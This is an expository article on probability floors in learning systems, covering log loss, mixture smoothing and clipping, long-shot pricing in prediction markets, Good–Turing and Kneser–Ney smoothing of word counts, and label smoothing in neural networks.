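# Probability floors in learning systems: smoothing, Cromwell's rule and forced exploration

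## What a probability floor is, and how its benefit and cost are measured

A probability floor is a deliberate minimum on the probability that a learner gives to an outcome, a hypothesis or an action. A "learner" here is anything that turns data into probabilities, such as a table of word counts, a weather service or a neural network. People set floors because giving something a probability of exactly zero can be a very serious mistake. But floors can also make a learner overstate the probability of things that really are almost impossible. A learner that gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event overstates its probability by a factor of ten thousand.

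A learner that predicts rain from raw frequencies, and has seen thirty dry days and no wet ones, gives rain a probability of 0/30, but it can still rain. Mourtada (2026) points out in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* that raw frequencies give zero probability to every category missing from the sample, and that rare categories are often missing.

Professional forecasts contain false zeros too. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, compared 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from late April 2016 with the weather that followed. In several cases the forecast was 0% and it rained. The forecasts' average squared error was 0.0676, which is reasonably good compared with about 0.082 for always forecasting 9%, the share of observations with rain. Their average log loss was infinite because it rained after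 some of the 0% forecasts.

The log loss of a prediction is −ln q, where q is the probability that the learner gave to what then happened. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. An event that the learner had put at 50% costs 0.69 nats, one at 10% costs 2.3, one at 0.1% costs 6.9, and one at 0% costs infinitely many, so a single false zero ruins the average over any number of good predictions. Squared error has no such cliff: a false zero costs 1, and that is the maximum. Australia's meteorological service told Painsky and Wornell that it typically judges its forecasts by squared error and by a simple count of wrong calls, so it had little reason to avoid zeros. (A published 0% may also be a rounded 0.4%, which is harmless to anyone who reads it that way.)

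To repair the forecasts, Painsky and Wornell fitted a two-parameter curve to forecasts and weather from January of that year, then used it to adjust the April forecasts. The curve turns a forecast of 0% into a small positive number, which is in effect a floor whose height is set by the data. Log loss fell from infinity to 0.234 nats, and squared error barely changed, from 0.0676 to 0.0675.

### Outcomes, hypotheses and actions

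The rain example has a floor on the probability of an outcome, which limits how badly one observation can surprise the learner. Smoothing word counts also puts a floor on outcomes, as does smoothing a neural network's labels and predictions. The minimums in estimates of disaster at the Large Hadron Collider and in forecasts of AI-caused extinction concern outcomes too, as does the problem of estimating language-model failures that no test has yet produced.

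A probability floor on a hypothesis preserves the ability to learn that it is true. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The standard floor here is Cromwell's rule, the statistician Dennis Lindley's advice to reserve prior probabilities of 0 and 1 for logical falsehoods and logical truths.

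For actions, the problem is missing data, because a learner that never takes an action learns nothing about its results. This category includes ε-exploration (taking a random action with small probability ε), clinical trials that give every treatment some chance of being assigned, logged decisions that someone later wants to re-analyse, and agents that reason about what would follow from choices they never make.

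### Measures of benefit and cost

Log loss scores a single prediction. To score a whole distribution, statisticians use relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, which is the average extra log loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. It equals the sum over outcomes of p(x) ln(p(x)/q(x)). The extra loss grows sharply when a forecast underestimates a probability and puts it near zero. Suppose the true chance of rain is 10%. A forecast of 19% adds an average of 0.031 nats a day compared with forecasting the true chance. A forecast of 1%, also nine points off, adds 0.144 nats, and a forecast of 0% makes the average loss infinite.

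Painsky and Wornell give a reason to care about log loss despite its severity. They prove that, for yes-or-no events, the excess loss under any smooth, convex score that rewards honest probabilities is at most a constant times the relative entropy, which is the expected excess log loss. Keeping log loss near its minimum therefore keeps these other scores near theirs. The Australian forecasts show that another score can be near its minimum while log loss is not.

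Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines probabilities as calibrated on a finite set of events if they add up to the number of events that occur, so of 100 events at 60%, 60 happen. If a learner spreads a total probability of 1 over mutually exclusive outcomes and exactly one occurs, the probabilities are always calibrated on the full set, with or without a floor. The floor's error shows only in a narrower set. If a thousand events each have a true chance of 1 in 1,000 but a stated chance of 1%, the stated probabilities add up to ten, while about one event happens. Höltgen also proves that probabilities correctly predict a decision-maker's total payoff if they are calibrated within each group of events that carry the same payoff. A floor on rare events breaks that condition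 whenever those events also have unusual stakes, as they often do.

A quantity is estimable if a learner can estimate it with tolerable error from the data it is able to collect. A website that shows a new layout to 1% of 10,000 visitors gets about 100 observations, enough to estimate the layout's success rate with a standard error of at most five percentage points. If the website never shows the layout, it cannot estimate that rate, however many visitors come.

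Relative entropy also determines roughly how many samples an estimate needs. In importance sampling, a statistician estimates an average under one distribution by drawing samples from another and reweighting them to correct for the difference. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the necessary and sufficient number of samples is about e raised to the relative entropy of the target from the sampling distribution. In the simplest case, the target puts all its weight on one outcome, which the sampling distribution produces 1% of the time. The relative entropy is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, and the formula gives 100 draws, about the average number needed to see that outcome once. If the sampling probability is zero, the required number is infinite. Estimation begins to work at this threshold, but a precise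 estimate needs more draws. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, derives an error term that shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes sixteen times as many draws.

Exploitability is how much an opponent who knows a learner's probabilities or habits can expect to gain from them. For two-player zero-sum games, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines it as the most that an opponent can win against a strategy, minus what the opponent would win in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing strategy alone. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 25% of the time, paper 60% and scissors 15%. At a dollar a round, an opponent who always plays scissors wins 60 rounds in 100 and loses 25, for an average gain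 of 35 cents a round. The equilibrium value is zero, so the exploitability is 0.35.

A floor can raise or lower exploitability. If the player switches to uniformly random play in half the rounds, exploitability drops by half. But suppose a fourth button forfeits the round. An otherwise perfect player who must press every button at least 1% of the time then loses a cent a round on average.

### The mixture formula and its two bounds

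Most floors on outcomes are versions of one formula:

q(x) = (1−ε) p(x) + ε u(x)

Here p is the learner's original distribution, ε is a small weight, and u is a spread-out reference distribution, often uniform. The result sums to one without further adjustment.

Two bounds follow from dropping one term at a time. Since ε u(x) is never negative, q(x) is at least (1−ε) p(x). Taking −ln of both sides gives

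−ln q(x) ≤ −ln p(x) − ln(1−ε),

so the mixture's log loss never exceeds the original's by more than −ln(1−ε), whatever happens. Dropping the other term, q(x) is at least ε u(x), and therefore

−ln q(x) ≤ ln(1/(ε u(x))),

which is a ceiling on the loss that does not depend on p. Gressmann, Király and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic supervised learning*, prove the same pair of bounds for average losses when the quantity to predict is a number between 0 and 1.

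With ε = 0.01 and ten equally weighted outcomes, u(x) is 0.1, so the probability floor ε u(x) is 0.001, a tenth of ε. Mixing adds at most −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats, to the loss on each prediction, and limits the loss to ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. If the original distribution gave a probability of one in a billion to an outcome that then happened, its loss would be 20.7 nats. The mixture would reduce that loss by 13.8 nats, which is as much as the maximum extra loss from nearly 1,400 ordinary predictions.

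The same numbers apply to estimation. No target distribution over these ten outcomes has a relative entropy from q above 6.9 nats, so by the Chatterjee–Diaconis formula, a learner sampling from q can reach the threshold for any of them with about 1,000 draws.

The most a floor can add to the loss is nearly proportional to ε, while the worst possible loss grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces the maximum added loss a hundredfold and raises the worst loss from 6.9 to 11.5 nats. This is often a good reason to use a tiny floor. *Logistic Regression* (2018) analyses a prediction algorithm for which more smoothing only worsens performance, but smooths anyway because its applications need bounded predictions.

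The amount of data needed, however, favors a higher floor. The slope of −ln q is 1/q in size, so it reaches 1,000 at a floor of 0.001 and 100,000 at a floor of 0.00001. Small errors in q then cause large errors in loss. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) attributes a change in the number of samples its method needs to this steepness.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives an upper bound, computable from training data, on a language model's average loss on new text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of V tokens. If the loss on one token can be arbitrarily large, a sample of ordinary text cannot rule out a very large average. The paper therefore mixes the model's probabilities with the uniform distribution at weight α, which gives every token a probability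 of at least α/V and caps the loss at ln(V/α). In the paper's illustration, V is 50,000 and the best α is near 0.1, so the cap is about 13 nats. The resulting bound, which holds for a smoothed and compressed version of the model, is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2. Smoothing accounts for a little under 0.5 of those 1.8 nats, which is substantial, but without some cap on the loss the method gives no bound.

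### Mixing, pseudo-counts and clipping

A learner that works from counts can get a floor by pretending to have seen every outcome a few extra times. These imaginary observations are pseudo-counts, and add-one smoothing is the version with one extra sighting each. University of Notre Dame's *Language Modeling* (2016), a set of course notes, shows that this is the mixture formula in another form. With N real observations, k possible outcomes and δ pseudo-counts for each, the weight on the uniform distribution is

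ε = kδ/(N + kδ).

The notes compare it to a flat tax on every word's probability, with the proceeds shared out equally.

With pseudo-counts, unlike a fixed ε, the weight on the uniform distribution falls as data accumulate. With ten outcomes and δ = 1, the weight is 0.5 after ten observations, 0.01 after 990 and 0.0001 after 99,990. Over predictions made after each of 1 to 100,000 observations, a fixed ε of 0.01 can raise total log loss by up to about 1,005 nats compared with raw frequencies, while the pseudo-counts can raise it by up to about 100. A fixed floor makes sense if the learner's error does not shrink with more data, for instance because the world may change. Otherwise it keeps adding log loss to guard against uncertainty that the data have mostly resolved.

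Clipping raises every probability below a chosen minimum to that minimum. It works for a single yes-or-no event, because the probability can be kept between 1% and 99% without changing anything else. With more outcomes, the clipped probabilities sum to more than one, and dividing each by the total to correct this pushes the smallest ones back below the minimum. For example, clipping (0.97, 0.03, 0, 0) at 0.1 gives (0.97, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which sums to 1.27, and dividing by 1.27 reduces each 0.1 to about 0.079.

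| Method | Result | Smallest entry |
|---|---|---|
| Original distribution | 0.97, 0.03, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Clip at 0.1, then rescale | 0.764, 0.079, 0.079, 0.079 | 0.079 |
| Clip at 0.1, take the excess from the largest entry | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mix with uniform, ε = 0.4 | 0.682, 0.118, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 |

Taking the excess only from entries above the floor restores the minimum, but it still gives the outcome that started at 3% the same probability as the two that started at zero. Mixing keeps the 3% outcome more likely than those two, but takes slightly more probability from the favourite.

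One can also leave the predictions alone and clip the score, counting any loss above 6.9 nats as 6.9. Gressmann and colleagues show that for small ε this gives almost the same average loss as mixing. But they prefer to change the predictions, because under a modified score an honest forecast no longer always has the lowest expected loss. With a cap of 6.9 nats, a forecaster who believes an event has a 1 in 2,000 chance does better by reporting zero. If the event happens, the loss is 6.9 nats either way, and if it doesn't, reporting zero avoids the small loss from reporting 1 in 2,000.

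### What a floor costs a bettor

Suppose someone assigns every event a probability of at least 1% and buys bets at those prices. A ticket that pays one dollar if a one-in-a-million event happens is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent, but this buyer pays a full cent for it. Ten thousand such tickets, on unrelated events, cost $100 and return one cent on average; about 99 times in 100, none of them wins. In log loss, the same error adds only 0.01 nats per event. The two measures differ so much because log loss averages the error over all predictions, while a ticket seller can choose only the events where the floor raises the buyer's price.

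Floors on separate events can even produce a certain loss. In a draw among 1,000 equally likely numbers, a 1% floor on each number makes a ticket that pays $1 if that number is drawn appear worth one cent. Buying a ticket on every number at that price costs $10 and pays exactly $1. The mixture formula avoids this loss because its probabilities over the 1,000 numbers still sum to one.

Real exchanges have something close to a floor on prices. Kalshi, a US prediction market, quotes contracts from 1 to 99 cents, according to the trading rules in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a test for automated traders. Long shots priced well above that minimum are also commonly overpriced. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) defines a price of 30 cents as calibrated when about 30% of contracts at that price win. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026)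 examined more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts and found that low-priced ones win far less often than their buyers need to break even after fees.

Results from Polymarket, another large prediction market, are less consistent. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated returns from 588 million trades. When they pooled all the money, purchases below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents per dollar, with a 95% interval from a loss of 47 cents to a gain of 8. With equal weight on each market, the loss was 6.3 cents. With equal weight on each event (an election, say, with one market per candidate), the same purchases gained 4.1 cents. Politics and cryptocurrency show clear losses under both of the main calculations, and sports does not. No deliberate floor produced these prices, so the results are evidence only about how much buyers lose on overrated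 long shots, and that estimate depends on the weighting.

In those data, with equal weight on each market, the cheap contracts paid out slightly more often than their prices implied, by 0.24 percentage points on average, and still lost money. A return divides the error by the price, so an error of half a point is minor at 9 cents and severe at 1 cent. A floor introduces errors at the lowest probabilities, where an error of a given size is largest relative to the stake.

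A trader who sells a one-cent ticket must set aside 99 cents to earn one, a return of only about 1% even if the event never happens. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found a pooled gain of 0.83% on purchases at 90 cents or more. Such small returns might explain why long shots stay overpriced, although buyers' losses were no smaller in events where sellers needed less cash.

A language model that keeps encountering new words clearly needs a floor, but for a buyer of million-to-one tickets, a floor would only distort the probabilities. Most uses fall between these two, and whether they need a floor depends first on the total true probability of the events the learner assigns zero. For words, we can estimate this total from the counts.

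## Word counts: add-one smoothing and Good–Turing estimates

Before neural networks, most language models were tables of counts. A bigram model, the simplest kind that uses context, predicts each word from the one before it. To estimate how likely "a" is after "read", it computes the share of occurrences of "read" in the training text that are followed by "a". The probability of a sentence is the product of the shares for its words.

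*An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* (Chen and Goodman, 1998) gives an example with three training sentences: "John read Moby Dick", "Mary read a different book" and "She read a book by Cher". Raw counts give "John read a book" a probability of about 0.06, but they give "Cher read a book" zero, because "read" never follows "Cher" in the training text and a single zero makes the whole product zero. The log loss on that sentence is therefore infinite. In speech recognition, the main use of these models at the time, the program looks for the sentence that best combines a high probability in the language model with a good fit to the sound. It can never pick a sentence with a probability of zero, however well that sentence fits the sound.

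Even a large sample of text omits many word sequences that appear in later text. *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing* (Manning and Schütze, 1999) cites a 1983 experiment with 1.5 million words of patent text, in which 23% of the three-word sequences in further text from the same source were new. Manning and Schütze also counted word pairs in five Jane Austen novels. "Was" occurs 9,409 times in them and is followed by 1,481 different words, but never by "inferior". A sixth novel, *Persuasion*, contains the clause "she was inferior to both sisters".

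### Laplace's rule

The oldest remedy is the add-one smoothing of the previous section, also called Laplace's rule. If d classes are possible, and N_j of the n observations belong to class j, the rule gives class j a probability of

(N_j + 1)/(n + d).

Mourtada notes that Laplace proposed add-one smoothing for two classes, using what statisticians would now call a Bayesian argument. If it rains each day with a fixed but unknown chance p, and every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before any data, then after k wet days out of n, Bayes's rule weights each value of p by pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, the probability of that record if p is the true chance. The weighted average of p, (k+1)/(n+2), is the probability of rain tomorrow. After thirty dry days it is 1/32, or about 3%. With more classes, the prior is uniform over all possible distributions on them.

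In the three-sentence example, add-one smoothing raises the probability of "Cher read a book" from zero to about 0.00003. It also lowers that of "John read a book" from 0.06 to 0.0001, which seems reasonable, since that sentence does not occur in the training text either.

A uniform prior is a mild assumption for two classes but becomes a very strong one for billions. In a distribution over 75 billion classes drawn at random from this prior, the most common class typically has only about 25 times the average probability, but language is far more uneven than that.

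Church and Gale (1989), in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, tested this on 44 million words of Associated Press newswire from 1988. They dealt the word pairs alternately into two halves to check estimates from one half against counts in the other. Manning and Schütze print figures from a later analysis of the same text. The training half has 22 million words and a vocabulary of 273,266, so about 74.7 billion pairs are possible, but only about 3.2 million occur in it. The pairs missing from the training half occurred an average of 0.000027 times each in the held-out half and together made up 9.2% of it.

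Add-one smoothing predicts 0.000295 occurrences for each missing pair, which is eleven times too many. Across the 74.7 billion missing pairs, this adds up to more than 99.9% of all the probability. In the mixture formula, the uniform distribution has a weight of 0.9997, so the 22 million words have almost no effect on the estimate. The first printings of the textbook put the missing pairs' share at 46.5%, a figure that still circulates. Stanford NLP Group's *Foundations of Statistical Natural Language Processing Errata and Clarifications* explains that the calculation mixed up two vocabulary sizes.

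Add-one smoothing takes away almost all the probability of pairs that did occur. Pairs that occurred nine times in the training half occurred 8.26 times on average in the other half, but add-one predicts 0.003, which is too low by a factor of 2,800. For very common pairs the factor approaches 3,400. Gale and Sampson (1995) also report in *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears* that add-one estimates for real language data are sometimes wrong by a factor of several thousand, and that for items in the sample they are always much less accurate than raw frequencies.

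Lidstone's rule adds a pseudo-count λ, which can be less than one, to each class, giving the estimate (N_j + λ)/(n + λd). The most popular choice is λ = ½, which statisticians call the Jeffreys–Perks law or the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator. On the newswire data, add-half still gives the missing pairs more than 99.9% of the probability. To match their true share of 9.2%, λ would have to be about 0.00003, which would be hard to guess in advance.

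Manning and Schütze point out that, even with the right λ, Lidstone's rule reduces all the larger counts by the same proportion, here about 9%, although the actual drop depends on the count. Pairs that occur once in the training half occur only 0.448 times on average in the other half, a drop of about 55%, while pairs that occur nine times drop by 8%.

Bad smoothing can be worse than ignoring context. When Manning and Schütze applied add-half to the Austen word pairs, the clause from *Persuasion* got a probability about 575 times lower than the frequencies of its separate words gave it. In *Poor Estimates of Context are Worse than None*, Gale and Church (1990) similarly found that neighbouring words did not help a spelling corrector choose the right correction when the probabilities came from raw frequencies or add-half smoothing, but did help when they came from the Good–Turing method.

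### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed this method while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total true probability of everything that has not yet appeared in the sample. Nobody can observe the missing mass directly, since it depends on the true probabilities. But the number of types that have appeared exactly once gives a good estimate of it. (A type is a distinct item, such as a particular word pair, and a token is one occurrence of it.)

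Suppose the tokens are independent draws, and type j has true probability p_j. The chance that type j does not appear in n draws is (1−p_j)ⁿ. When it is absent it contributes p_j to the missing mass, so the expected missing mass after n draws is

Σ p_j (1−p_j)ⁿ.

Now take one more draw and count the types that appear exactly once among the n+1. For type j to do so, it must come up in one of the n+1 positions and in none of the others, which has probability (n+1) p_j (1−p_j)ⁿ. The expected number of such types is therefore

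(n+1) Σ p_j (1−p_j)ⁿ.

The two sums are the same. So the expected missing mass after n draws equals the expected number of types that appear once in n+1 draws, divided by n+1. In practice one uses the observed count in place of the expected one and ignores the difference between n and n+1. If t(1) is the number of types that appear once,

missing mass ≈ t(1)/n.

A quick way to see why this works is to remove a random token from the sample and check whether its type occurs in the rest. It doesn't if the type occurred only once, and the chance of picking such a token is t(1)/n.

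Gale and Sampson apply the formula to a database of recorded speech. They classify sounds as consonants, full vowels and reduced vowels, and count the strings of consonants and reduced vowels that occur between two full vowels. The sample has 30,902 strings, and 120 types occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 120/30,902, or 0.0039, so about 39 of another 10,000 strings from similar speech should be of types that the database lacks. They also apply the formula to Chinese nouns with the plural suffix *men*, where 268 of the 6,551 tokens are the only ones of their type. The estimated missing mass is about 0.04, ten times as high, which suggests that many more nouns can take the suffix than the 683 in the sample.

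The formula is very accurate on the newswire data. In the training half, 2,018,046 pairs occur once, so the held-out half should contain about that many occurrences of new pairs. It contains 2,019,187. Church and Gale made the two halves as alike as they could, and they report that splitting the year into two six-month periods instead produces quite different samples. The formula estimates how often new pairs will occur in more of the same text, and the estimate may not hold if the source changes.

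The same reasoning corrects the other counts. For types that occur r times, one compares the total probability of those types after n draws with the number of types that occur r+1 times after n+1 draws. The result is that a type with r occurrences should be treated as if it had

r* = (r+1) t(r+1)/t(r)

of them, where t(r) is the number of types that occur r times. In the newswire data 449,721 pairs occur twice, so a pair that occurs once counts as 2 × 449,721/2,018,046, or 0.446 occurrences. The table compares the methods with what happened in the held-out half.

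| Occurrences in the training half | Average in the held-out half | Add one | Add 0.00003 | Good–Turing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000027 | 0.000295 | 0.000027 | 0.000027 |
| 1 | 0.448 | 0.0006 | 0.91 | 0.446 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.0009 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 4.21 | 0.0018 | 4.54 | 4.22 |
| 9 | 8.26 | 0.0029 | 8.17 | 8.25 |

The "add 0.00003" column has an unfair advantage, because that λ comes from the held-out half. Good–Turing uses only the training half.

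In smaller samples, there may be no type that occurs eleven times, and the formula then turns ten occurrences into zero, which is absurd. Gale and Sampson's version, Simple Good–Turing, avoids this by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of r and t(r) and using the line wherever the raw numbers become too erratic. They tested it on twenty artificial texts of 100,000 words each, for which they knew the true probabilities. For types with zero to ten occurrences, add-half was typically wrong by a factor of three and Simple Good–Turing by about 15%. A third method, which divided a single pseudo-observation among all the types, was typically wrong by a factor of about 400. The two pseudo-count methods did worse even though they had the advantage of being given the true vocabulary size.

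Good–Turing does not always provide a floor, however, because its estimate of the missing mass is zero when nothing in the sample occurs exactly once. In a sample of thirty dry days, the only type, "dry", occurs thirty times, so the estimated probability of rain is again zero. Good suggested to Gale and Sampson that pseudo-counts might suit problems with few types, say fewer than fifty.

### Dividing the missing mass

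Good–Turing estimates the total for all missing pairs, but not how to divide it among them. The 0.000027 in the table is that total divided equally among 74.7 billion pairs, so it depends on which pairs are considered possible. Church and Gale's 1989 analysis used the combined vocabulary of both halves, 400,653 words, which leaves about 160 billion missing pairs. The average then falls to 0.000013, while the total stays at about 9%.

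Giving every unseen word pair an equal share of the probability is a poor guess, since a pair of common words is usually more likely than a pair of rare ones. Church and Gale grouped the unseen pairs by the product of their two words' frequencies. This let them distinguish about 1,200 levels of probability, spread over five orders of magnitude, among pairs with a count of zero.

Gale and Sampson recommend the same approach wherever an item has parts. In a grammatically annotated collection of English, they found 34,204 noun phrases, which covered 74 of the 1,944 kinds that the annotation scheme allows. Twelve kinds occur once, so the missing mass is 0.00035, and dividing it equally would give each missing kind about 2 in 10 million. Instead, they multiplied the frequencies of each kind's features, such as singular or plural, and rescaled the results to the same total. The kind of phrase in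 "my son and he were room-mates" then gets about 5 in a million, while an exclamation like "These dead!" gets about 1 in a billion.

Kneser–Ney smoothing, from 1995, refines this for word sequences. The problem it addresses is that a word can be common and still be unlikely in a new context. Chen and Goodman's example is "Francisco", which may occur often in a text but only after "San". Its high frequency is a bad reason to expect it after some other word. Kneser–Ney therefore ranks words by how many different words they follow. In Chen and Goodman's version, the probability of word w after word v is

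max(c(v,w) − D, 0)/c(v) + (D × u(v)/c(v)) × b(w).

Here c(v,w) is the count of the pair, c(v) is the count of v, and u(v) is the number of different words that follow v. The last factor, b(w), is the share of all distinct pairs that end in w. The method subtracts a constant discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every pair that occurs and redistributes the total subtracted according to b(w). A constant discount fits the newswire data well. Pairs that occurred three to nine times in the training half occurred, on average, between 0.74 and 0.79 fewer times in the other half.

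The three-sentence text has 17 distinct word pairs, counting the start and end of a sentence as words. Three of them end in "read" and one ends in "Moby". A standard formula for the discount, t(1)/(t(1) + 2t(2)), gives 16/18, or 0.89. After "Cher", Kneser–Ney then gives "read" a probability of 0.16 and "Moby" 0.05, whereas add-one gives both 1/12.

Chen and Goodman compared the leading methods on several collections of text at many sample sizes. Their variant of Kneser–Ney consistently beat all the others, and in speech recognition better smoothing cut the share of wrong words by up to one percentage point.

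A word missing from the training text still has a b(w) of zero. Manning and Schütze describe the usual solution, which is to replace every word that occurs only once with a single "unknown word" marker and treat the marker as a word. Words that occur once are again used to estimate the probability of words that do not occur at all.

### Smoothing for an unlucky sample

If add-one smoothing does so badly on text, it may seem odd that statisticians still study it. Mourtada's reason is that it comes with a guarantee for every possible distribution. The expected relative entropy between the true distribution and Laplace's estimate is at most

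ln(1 + (d−1)/(n+1)),

which is less than d/n. With ten classes and 1,000 observations this is 0.009 nats. Raw frequencies have no such limit.

For the newswire pairs, the same bound is 8.1 nats, the logarithm of 3,400, the factor by which add-one underestimates common pairs. A guarantee that covers every distribution must cover nearly uniform ones, where the sample reveals little about each class. Mourtada argues that most real distributions have a few common classes and many rare ones, and that a learner can exploit this by setting λ from the data. He proposes λ = D/d, where D here is the number of distinct classes in the sample, so the pseudo-counts add up to D observations instead of d. For the newswire text, the total is 3.2 million instead of 74.7 billion, and the missing pairs get about 13% of the probability. This estimate is still above the true 9.2%, but it is much closer than add-one's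 99.9%, and unlike the Good–Turing estimate it never falls to zero.

These are results about averages, and an average can look fine even if a few samples are badly misleading. Mourtada therefore also asks how to keep the error small in all but a fraction of samples of about δ. The answer is to smooth more heavily as δ shrinks:

λ = max{1, ln(1/δ)/d}.

The pseudo-counts total d or ln(1/δ) observations, whichever is larger. With ten classes, the rule is identical to Laplace's until δ falls below about 1 in 22,000. With this rule, the error is at most a constant times (d + ln d × ln(1/δ))/n in all but a fraction 4δ of samples. The constant in the proof is 110,000, so the theorem establishes how the error scales but is not useful as a numerical guarantee.

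Mourtada also proves that no estimator can do fundamentally better. Suppose that in one world only the first class ever occurs, while in another some second class occurs with probability ln(1/δ)/n. The second class is missing from a fraction of about δ of all samples from the second world, and these samples look exactly like those from the first. (An AI system that has passed every test so far presents the same ambiguity.) An estimator must give the same answer for such a sample in both worlds. Assigning the other classes a very low probability leads to a large loss in the second world, and assigning them a higher one increases the loss in the first. The problem gets worse with many classes, because nothing in the sample indicates which of the d−1 others might exist. The learner has to spread a small probability over all of them, which produces the factor ln d.

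Suppose there are two classes, all 1,000 observations belong to the first, and δ is one in a million. Laplace's rule gives the second class a probability of 1/1,002, or about 0.001. Since ln(1,000,000) is about 13.8, Mourtada's rule sets λ to 6.9, which gives an estimate of 6.9/1,013.8, or about 0.007. In the argument's second world, the true probability of the second class is 0.0138, and a sample of 1,000 contains no observations from that class about once in a million times.

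| | Laplace, λ = 1 | Mourtada, λ = 6.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the second class | 0.0010 | 0.0068 |
| Average extra loss if that class never occurs | 0.0010 nats | 0.0068 nats |
| Average extra loss if its true probability is 0.0138 | 0.0236 nats | 0.0028 nats |
| Loss when it occurs | 6.9 nats | 5.0 nats |

The heavier smoothing reduces the larger of the two average losses from 0.0236 to 0.0068 nats, but slightly increases the loss if the second class does not exist. If the true probability of the second class is 0.0138, the heavier rule also has a higher average log loss than Laplace's rule in about four-fifths of samples of this size. A typical sample then contains 14 cases of the second class, from which Laplace's rule estimates 1.5% and the heavier rule 2.1%.

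After 1,000 observations without the second class, the heavier rule has the lower average log loss only if the class's true probability is above about 0.3%. At 0.3%, 1,000 observations without it would happen about one time in twenty, so such a probability is possible but not very likely. A speech recogniser processes thousands of sentences and can tolerate a few large errors, so it does best with the most accurate estimate of the missing mass that the counts allow. Assigning seven times Laplace's probability makes sense for someone who gets only one sample and must avoid being badly wrong about it.

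## Neural networks: smoothed labels, and word probabilities that are never zero

A table of raw word counts is full of zeros, but a neural network's predictions contain none. The network's last layer gives each of K classes a score z, which can be any number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)).

The exponential of any number is positive, so every class gets some probability, though it can be extremely small. A class whose score is 30 below the top score gets about a ten-trillionth of the top class's probability.

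Ordinary training pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1. The target for each training image is 1 for the right class and 0 for all others, and the log loss keeps falling as the gap between the right class's score and the others grows, however large the gap already is. A network that already classifies its training images correctly can therefore lower its loss just by becoming more confident, even if it will often be wrong on new images.

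### Label smoothing

Label smoothing applies the mixture formula to the targets. The right class gets 1−ε+ε/K instead of 1, and every other class gets ε/K instead of 0. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the targets are 0.9001 and 0.0001. Log loss is lowest when the prediction equals the target, so the best gap between the right score and each of the others is now finite:

ln(0.9001/0.0001) = ln 9,001 ≈ 9.1.

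With this gap, the loss per training image is 1.0 nats. With a gap of 20 it would be 2.0 nats, so training now penalises extreme confidence. The best-fitting network gives the right class a probability of about 90% on every training image. On a new image, though, the softmax can still give some class 99%, because the floor is set in the training targets and the outputs stay above it only as far as the network has learned to match them.

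Label smoothing was already common in image recognition, speech recognition and translation when Müller, Kornblith and Hinton examined its effect on calibration in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019). They measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each group, weighted by group size. They also tried temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a single constant, the temperature, after training.

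| Task | Ordinary training | Label smoothing | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 100 classes | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| English–German translation | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Smoothing removed at least half of the error on every task, but a single constant chosen after training removed slightly more.

In translation, smoothing improved the output but made the probabilities worse, as measured by log loss. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which smoothing raised a translation model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 25.3 to 25.8. It also raised log loss by about 0.05 nats per token. In their own experiments, the model without smoothing had the lower log loss at every temperature they tried.

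Smoothing also erases information about which wrong answers are nearly right. An ordinary network may give a picture of a toy poodle a much higher score for "miniature poodle" than for "tench", a kind of fish, but the smoothed target gives both wrong classes the same probability, ε/K. This matters in distillation, where a small "student" network learns from a larger "teacher" network's probabilities. On handwritten digits, Müller and colleagues found that a teacher trained on smoothed labels made fewer errors than an ordinary one (0.59% against 0.67%), but its student made more errors than the ordinary teacher's student (0.91% against 0.74%). A later study, *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021), disputes how general this result is and argues that smoothing a teacher's labels usually does more good than harm.

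### Confidence in the wrong answers

A network can be well calibrated on average and still be bad at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Selective classification depends on that separation, because the system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. It might leave the other cases to a person. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, trained networks that differed only in the amount of smoothing. When the networks had to classify every image, smoothing reduced errors slightly. But to keep errors on ImageNet to 1% of the answers given, every smoothed network had to decline nearly all the images.

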